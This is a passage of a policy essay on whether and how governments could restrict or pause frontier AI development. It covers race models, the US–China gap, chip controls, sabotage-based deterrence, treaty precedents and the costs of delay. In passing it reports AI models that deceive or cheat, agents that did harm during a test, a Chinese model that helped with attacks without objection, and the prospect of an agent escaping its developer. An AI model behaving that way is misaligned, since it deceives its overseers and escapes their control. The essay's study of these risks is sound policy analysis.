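Roussel and colleagues also argue that fear of losing control is growing, which would make a moratorium more likely. Their evidence is mostly open letters and opinion polls, which show more about the views of scientists and voters than about those of the leaders who would have to sign an agreement. One of the team is Aguirre, whose institute organised several of the letters.

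Companies have similar incentives, but a company that falls behind loses customers rather than its independence. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic describe something close to a trust dilemma when they say they would accept limits that also bound their competitors. A government can impose such limits on all the companies, but no authority can impose them on the United States or China.

### What happens to safety in a race

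Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, asked how many precautions teams would drop once a race had begun. Their model makes four assumptions:

- Chance gives each of n teams a capability c between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI, so every precaution costs speed.
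- The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Here e measures hostility. At 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A larger μ means that skill counts for more and cutting corners for less. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others are doing. If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, they all choose s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

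| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More hostility between teams always raises the risk. Adding teams usually does too, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

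In this model, knowledge of the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. When every team's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the team in second place and e is the hostility between teams. The leader therefore takes fewer precautions when a rival is close behind. Public knowledge can still be safer than each team knowing only its own capability, if hostility is low and skimping on safety brings a large advantage. But neither is ever safer than complete ignorance, in which teams don't know even their own capability.

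That seems to count against inspections, which could show each government how close the other is. But the teams in this model cannot agree to stop, so it leaves out the main benefit of inspections, which is evidence that a rival is keeping its word. The model does give inspectors a reason to report whether a country complies without revealing how capable its AI systems are.

### How far China is behind

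If the leader's safety depends on its lead, the size of the American lead matters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes two measures of it. The backward-looking gap is the time since American models first scored as well as the best Chinese model does now. The forward-looking gap is the time China will need to match today's best American model, so it has to be forecast.

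The estimated gap between Chinese and American models also depends on the test. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, was about 1.5 months behind on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of that index. On Epoch AI's broader capabilities index, K3 fell between two American models that were 4.4 and 5.3 months old.

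CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, about eight months behind. CAISI used nine benchmarks, including two that developers could not have trained on. Epoch AI finds that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023.

| Measure | Chinese models | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | About 1.5 months |
| Epoch AI's index, looking back | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
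| Epoch AI's index, average since 2023 | Best available at each time | 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 |
| CAISI's benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |
| scaling01's forecast, looking forward | Moonshot's next models, compared with Mythos Preview | About 8.6 months |

Newspapers often report a much smaller gap between US and Chinese models. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites 2.7%, from Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3%. These are differences in test scores, and a small difference in scores can take many months to close.

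A gap of four to nine months is a reasonable estimate from the public evidence, but the real gap may be larger because that evidence leaves out models that American companies still keep internal. For example, Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it.

According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Six months may be an underestimate, because some Chinese progress comes from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If American companies stopped, Chinese developers would have no stronger model to learn from once they caught up.

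### Chip controls as leverage and irritant

American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which Amodei wants to keep, are meant to preserve the US lead. They can increase both Δ and e, because they slow Chinese developers but also add to hostility. They make the leader safer only if they increase the lead proportionally more than the hostility, and nobody has measured either effect.

Washington could also offer to relax its export controls in return for limits on Chinese training that inspectors can check. It has less to offer if it relaxes them beforehand, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that the United States has done so repeatedly, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. China was still under considerable pressure by late November, when Ahmed (2026)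 reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

The leverage will not last if China learns to make enough good chips itself. Inspectors would also find those chips harder to track, because they would bypass the few foreign suppliers that a global register depends on.

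### Open-weight models

Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. CAISI (2026) judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release, and Kimi K3 has since beaten it at hacking tasks. Epoch AI estimates that since January the best open-weight models have been, on average, only four months behind the best closed ones.

A treaty that restricted training but allowed companies to publish weights would leave everyone else close to the frontier. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that, in joint tests by the British and American governments, the Chinese model Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than the best American models but helped with attacks without objection. China would therefore have to restrict publication as well as training. That would be a large concession, because free weights help Chinese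 companies win users abroad. Restricting publication would also do nothing about the weights already published.

### What each side fears

American leaders talk mostly about the danger of losing the AI race. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A government that thinks this way sees a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back.

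China's view is harder to establish. Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that it is trying to reach superintelligence first, and little of the secrecy that surrounded early nuclear weapons. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But Roussel and colleagues note that in 2025 the head of Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. That is one company's plan, but the Chinese government could adopt it quickly if it came to believe the Americans were racing.

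ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that both countries have expressed concern about AI's dangers. A government can express concern without limiting its own AI development. Either government could give better evidence of its concern by delaying a large training run and letting the other confirm the delay.

### Sabotage instead of a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to restrain each other even without a treaty, a result they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A country that saw a rival close to superintelligence would fear for its survival and sabotage the project. Because both sides would know this, neither would try for dominance. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, describes the means of sabotage as cyberattacks on data centres or even physical strikes on computing and energy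 infrastructure.

In nuclear deterrence, a country threatens to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM it acts beforehand, so it doesn't need to prove who did what. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest that fully autonomous AI research should trigger sabotage. They want governments to discuss such limits in advance, agree on escalating responses that start mild, and avoid fortifying data centres so heavily that rivals panic.

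Critics doubt that a rival could detect the trigger in time. David Abecassis of MIRI argues that autonomous research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put this at months or years, and that states could agree on an earlier trigger. Events since then have made detection look harder. AI is taking over research gradually, and even METR, which had staff inside Anthropic, could not say confidently whether the company's models had crossed its own threshold. A foreign intelligence service would have to make that judgement with less information and then decide whether to attack.

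Another objection is that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, argue that a country loses its project whether it abandons it or has it sabotaged, so it may as well go ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is still useful because a country that went ahead would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions.

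The most serious danger is war between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and Khoja say this danger comes from any race to superintelligence and that clear rules would reduce it. They are right that the temptation to attack exists with or without a doctrine, but a doctrine that makes sabotage normal also makes a mistaken attack more likely. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. If both governments reason that way, the threat is not credible.

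MAIM discourages one country from getting far ahead, but two countries could still advance together, each too slowly to alarm the other, and build something neither could control. A treaty could prevent this. Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence partly as a way to get a treaty, since states that can already disrupt each other's projects have a reason to accept inspections.

### What earlier agreements achieved

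Arms control is rare, according to research that Katzke and Futerman cite, because a country has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers itself. Arms control is easier when military and civilian uses look different and the technology is not part of everyday life. In 2024, Katzke and Futerman thought a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. But in late 2026 the companies closest to superintelligence train their models for ordinary customers, so the comparison with past agreements is less favourable than the pair had hoped.

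In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, helped limit their spread, as did American security guarantees and pressure on allies. The treaty did not stop India, Pakistan or Israel, which never joined, or North Korea, which left, from building nuclear weapons. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors in the 1980s while it was a member.

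The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly requires countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. An AI halt would require those in the lead to stop, which is closer to the American Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. That plan failed because the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first, while the Americans wanted inspections and penalties in place before they did. Washington and Beijing could easily have the same argument about who moves first. Model weights are also much easier to copy than uranium or plutonium.

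**The Biological Weapons Convention.** President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the convention banned such weapons from 1975. Most members appear to have complied, and using these weapons remains taboo. But the convention did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union, one of its three sponsors, secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. An anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Defectors later exposed the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted it in 1992. Ken Alibek, one of the defectors, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

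This is an extreme case of the trust dilemma, because the United States really did abandon biological weapons but the Soviets did not believe it. Restraint in AI should be easier to verify, since a large data centre is more visible than a laboratory. But it is harder for the United States to accept, because it regards AI as a source of both wealth and military power. It gave up little by abandoning biological weapons, since it already had nuclear ones.

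Every country has joined the **Montreal Protocol**, a 1987 agreement that has ended nearly all production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Members restricted trade with non-members, and MIRI's draft treaty has similar restrictions. Rich countries also helped poorer ones pay for the change. When emissions of one banned chemical rose after 2012, scientists detected the increase in the air and traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell again. But the protocol had two main advantages that an AI agreement could not copy. Manufacturers had substitutes for the banned chemicals, and scientists could detect cheating by measuring the atmosphere.

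**Heritable gene editing.** In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to create babies from gene-edited embryos until the method was safe and society broadly agreed to it. FLI's superintelligence statement sets almost the same two conditions. No treaty backed the summit's norm, and in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and over the next seven years nobody else announced a similar birth.

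This norm survived a violation, which is encouraging, but breaking it brought He Jiankui neither wealth nor power. Parents who want to avoid passing on a disease can usually screen embryos instead, so few people had a strong reason to follow him. An AI company that broke a similar norm could gain billions of dollars in revenue, and its government might decide to protect it.

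## Would a restriction leave people safer?

Governments could agree on a limit, keep to it and still make the world more dangerous. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists fourteen ways in which a pause or the campaign for one could backfire. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, takes many of the same objections seriously but still supports restraint. Carlsmith works at Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity.

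### What builds up behind a limit

If governments stop the training of new models while engineers keep making chips and finding better methods, capability would jump when the limit lifts, because developers could use all the accumulated chips and methods at once. Bostrom thinks this could be riskier than steady progress, partly because people would have no chance to adapt to the intermediate systems. At worst, the halt would last until dangerous models could run on home computers, which nobody could police.

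The size of the jump when a limit ends depends on what the limit covers. If chips and better methods each triple developers' effective computing power every year, a two-year halt on training alone leaves them with 81 times as much as before. Freezing the stock of chips as well cuts that to 9 times, and if research also runs at half its usual pace, it falls to 3 times.

Some of this slowing would happen without a ban, because researchers need chips for experiments and companies that cannot train large models have less reason to buy more chips. The jump after the limit is lifted is also unlikely to take capability past where it would have been without a halt, and safety researchers would have gained two years. But several generations of models might arrive at once. Governments could avoid much of this by lifting the limit in stages. Carlsmith would rather have developers meet a standard before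 each new level than have a single pause after which the race resumes.

### Less careful developers

A limit that binds only careful developers gives everyone else time to catch up. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, an outsider with 10% of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in about 27 months, and one with 1% in about 53. If the computation needed instead falls sixfold each year, as Epoch AI estimates, they would take about 15 and 31 months.

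A pause would probably slow those gains, though AI that does research could speed them up again. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition that controlled chips could be reasonably confident of holding back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but doubts that it could do so for decades.

Bostrom adds that a pause with an exemption for national security could move AI development from companies to armed forces, which would be less open and perhaps less competent at safety research. Carlsmith also criticises safety advocates for being reluctant to admit that democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian states, which could then use AI to gain lasting dominance. A treaty that includes China reduces this danger but does not remove it, because a country that is behind can keep advancing until it reaches the cap.

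The objection is most serious for a company that stops alone. It could put more of its resources into safety research and share the results, but its rivals would go on creating the risk it wanted to avoid. Häggström nevertheless favours "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). The writer Scott Alexander recently argued against it, while Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin defended it.

Bostrom is more favourable to a pause by the leader that lasts only while it stays ahead. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends automatically when a rival catches up. With leads of a few months, it cannot last long.

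### Surveillance and concentrated power

OpenAI warned in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would take something like global surveillance. That warning applies to some restrictions much more than others. Inspectors can monitor large data centres without watching the general public, but research is harder to monitor because people can do some of it on ordinary computers or in conversation. Carlsmith thinks the monitoring needed to be highly confident that no secret project existed would be much more frightening than the monitoring of chips. The need for such monitoring is a strong objection to the research ban in MIRI's draft treaty. Without a research ban, however, better methods make a cap on computing power less effective over time, so a government that wants a longer halt has to accept more intrusive monitoring.

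Restrictions could also concentrate power. Within one country, a regulator can approve AI systems without controlling them, much as the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any. Carlsmith sees no neutral body that could do this for the United States and China. To approve a new American model, international inspectors might have to study its developer's methods, and the US government would expect Chinese inspectors to pass them on to China. If the two countries shared their secrets, the United States would give up its lead. If they merged their projects, one organisation would control the most powerful AI. If they approved nothing, the pause would never end. A neutral data centre, which Harack and colleagues have so far only proposed, might let inspectors test a model without learning how it works.

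MIRI's treaty would also protect the companies that are ahead today. They could keep selling existing models trained far above the cap, while a newcomer could not train anything comparable. At first, only the United States and China would have votes. A waiting period like Amodei's would protect the leader less, since rivals could narrow the gap while the leader waits.

Aguirre replies that the race concentrates power by moving much of the economy into AI systems run by a handful of companies. That is a good reason to want some limits, but it does not make every limit safe. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date, which MIRI's draft lacks.

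### What a year's delay costs

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.73%. If AGI would either end all these deaths at once or kill everyone, 0.73% of the people now alive would die during a year's delay. To save as many of them on average, the delay would have to cut the risk of everyone dying by about 0.7 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.3%.

The break-even point is slightly lower than that, because AGI would have saved the people who die during the delay only if it had gone well. If d is the yearly death rate and p is the risk of launching now, each year of delay must cut the risk by roughly d × (1 − p) to break even. The table applies this correction only where it gives a risk.

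| Assumption | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AGI ends all deaths | 0.73 points |
| AGI ends half of all deaths | 0.37 points |
| AGI ends all deaths, but launching now carries a 30% risk | 0.51 points |
| AGI ends all deaths, and 2.5% of people die each year (Bostrom's rate) | 2.5 points |
| Only humanity's survival counts, and other dangers threaten it by 0.1% a year (Carlsmith's rate) | 0.1 points |

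Postponing AGI by a year would postpone the cures it leads to by a year, even if they would come long after AGI. The delay would do less harm if weaker AI could find some of the cures in the meantime. Aguirre expects "Tool AI", which would lack AGI's combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, to transform medicine and speed up science. Carlsmith suspects that giving up AGI would mean losing more than Aguirre hopes.

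Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching would therefore raise average life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the risk that it kills everyone. That holds for any risk below 97%.

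The 97% figure is of little use for judging a pause, because governments can also wait and launch later. Bostrom's next model covers that case. Let p₀ be the risk today and r the rate at which safety work reduces it, and let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best time to wait is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in the square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is best. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5%. The next table compares this value with today's actual death rate, assuming safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

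| Risk today | Best delay at Bostrom's death rate | Best delay at today's death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 5 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 12 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 20 years |

Bostrom's rate spreads deaths evenly over the next 40 years, but most of them will come late in that period. Today's death rate is therefore the better guide to a delay of a few years. It understates the deaths during the longest delays in the table, because the people now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged. Carlsmith also thinks 2.5% is too high, by an important margin.

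Both columns count only people alive today. Bostrom notes that the old and the ill among them have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. Giving weight to future generations usually favours a longer wait, since extinction would prevent them from existing and a delay would do them little harm. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said that the paper's viewpoint was not the one to adopt when all things are considered. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström still reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent.

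The calculations also weaken the case for waiting until AGI is almost certain to be safe, as some campaigners would. If the risk is 1% and a year of safety work removes a tenth of it, the risk falls by 0.1 percentage points. That is too little to justify the delay for the sake of people now alive and, on Carlsmith's figures, only just enough to justify it for the sake of humanity's survival. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) similarly found that a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity to take.

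### Pausing late instead of early

Bostrom would move quickly towards AGI and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. His argument depends on a "safety windfall" once the system exists, when researchers can test it directly and use it to help with safety work. He expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year, followed by diminishing returns. On this view, an early pause would use up time and political goodwill when they could do little to improve safety.

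That is a good argument for saving most of a limited delay for later, but it assumes that someone will be able to stop at the right moment. Companies only a few months apart may be unable to stop, and if AI has taken over most of the research, the moment could pass before anyone recognises it. A system can also do harm before deployment, as the agents in the July incident did during a test. Governments that want to pause late therefore need to set up inspections and legal powers early, which Carlsmith calls "building the brakes".

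### Is the danger overstated?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the most influential case against drastic intervention in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the economy slowly, because companies have to build products, reorganise work and comply with regulations before a new ability has much effect. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They argue that policies built on fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal.

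The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* sets out the drawbacks of such policies. Nuclear controls could target enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck, whereas the techniques for building AI are widely known and others can match the best models within months. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, governments would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to capable closed ones, and perhaps what researchers may publish. When the US government restricted encryption software, it opened a criminal investigation into a programmer. It later gave up most of those controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

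Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to build resilience, making society better able to withstand attacks from any source. Hospitals, schools and power grids would get help to find and fix weaknesses in their software, and companies that make synthetic DNA would screen orders better. They argue that if governments rely on restrictions instead, a single breakthrough that makes training cheaper could undo them, and the damage could be greater "when the dam eventually breaks".

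Resilience deserves funding whether or not anyone restricts AI, but it protects better against misuse than against loss of control. Slow adoption offers little protection against either. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. The same is true of an AI agent that escapes from its developer. Their estimate that restrictions gain only a few months applies best to limits on release, because a cap on training that bound every country would hold back open-weight models too. They do see value in testing models before release, since it can give defenders time to prepare.

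The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, including that adoption will be slow, that AI progress faces strict speed limits, and that people can control advanced AI without aligning it. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, argues that many informed people expect rapid self-improvement and that sceptics should not dismiss the idea as the work of charlatans. However, Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, gives a reason for caution about the evidence. He points out that Anthropic itself commissioned METR's estimate of the company's acceleration, which appeared shortly before the company sold shares to the public.

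Narayanan's recent position leaves more room for limits than the original essay did. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said in July that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break such as recursive self-improvement (RSI). In a September post, he still saw no imminent intelligence explosion. Companies where AI now writes almost all the software have not multiplied their output, and people are still needed for work that is hard to specify as a task. But he wants to keep that human bottleneck because it lets people stay in control. He considers "full RSI", in which the bottleneck disappears, a more important and tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds. Narayanan, a leading sceptic, and the head of Anthropic now both want to prevent full RSI.

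### What the time would be for

Alignment research is the usual answer. Some safety work needs stronger models than today's, but a good deal does not.

| Work | Does it need stronger models? |
|---|---|
| Protecting weights and logging what agents do | No |
| Finding out why today's models deceive or cheat | No |
| Building verification devices, writing laws and improving biological defences | No |
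| Having AI do alignment research | Partly: today's models can do some of it |
| Testing ways to supervise AI that is more capable than people | Yes, for a realistic test |
| Final checks before deploying AGI | Yes, they need the system itself |
| Enhancing human intelligence so that people can solve alignment | No, but it would probably take more than a decade |

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares favour the plan in the last row, because they doubt that even today's best human researchers could solve the problem. Carlsmith would rather use AI for alignment research, since AI labour is faster and more plentiful than human labour. The choice affects what a restriction should allow. A halt lasting decades might allow enough time for human enhancement, whereas automated alignment research needs capable models and many chips, which MIRI's treaty would tightly restrict.

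The time gained by a restriction could be used for more than alignment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that some other work can't wait until an aligned superintelligence is available to help. For example, rules about who may control such a system are much harder to write once someone controls it.

The case for delay is weakest on how much an extra year would improve safety. Amodei's hopes for an extra year or two rest on judgement rather than measurement. Bostrom assumes a rate of safety progress in his models, and nobody has a reliable estimate to replace it.

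The indirect evidence is mixed. Anthropic's security fixes suggest that extra months can improve protection against theft. Its agents also succeeded on one alignment problem, but that is less encouraging because their method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. OpenAI may have made GPT-6.1's successor safer in the weeks between shelving GPT-6.1 and releasing the newer model, but that is the company's own assessment.

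The larger the risk from AGI, the smaller the share of it that safety work must remove to justify a delay. At today's death rate, a year's delay is worthwhile for people now alive if the risk is 20% and a year of safety work removes about a thirtieth of it. If the risk is 2%, the work would have to remove more than a third.

### Which limits the objections count against

| Objection | A halt | Pacing | Acting alone |
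|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and ideas accumulate | Strong if chipmaking and research continue | Weak, because waits are short | Weak, because rivals keep using new ideas |
| Less careful developers take over | Strong if major countries stay outside | Moderate if only one country slows down | Strong |
| Enforcement needs surveillance | Strong for a ban on research, weaker for a cap on large training runs | Weak, because inspectors watch a few companies | Does not apply |
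| Leaders become entrenched | Strong if existing models stay on sale and new ones are banned | Moderate, because safety rules cost newcomers more | Does not apply |
| Benefits arrive late | Grows with each year | Weak for delays of months | Weak, because rivals supply most of the benefits |
| The danger is overstated | Strong | Weaker for rules that apply only when AI takes over research | Moderate, because the company bears most of the cost |

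Pacing does better than a halt in most rows of the table partly because it restricts development less. If alignment needs ten years of work, a few 90-day waits will not provide enough time, and the harms of a long halt would have to be weighed against a much larger risk.
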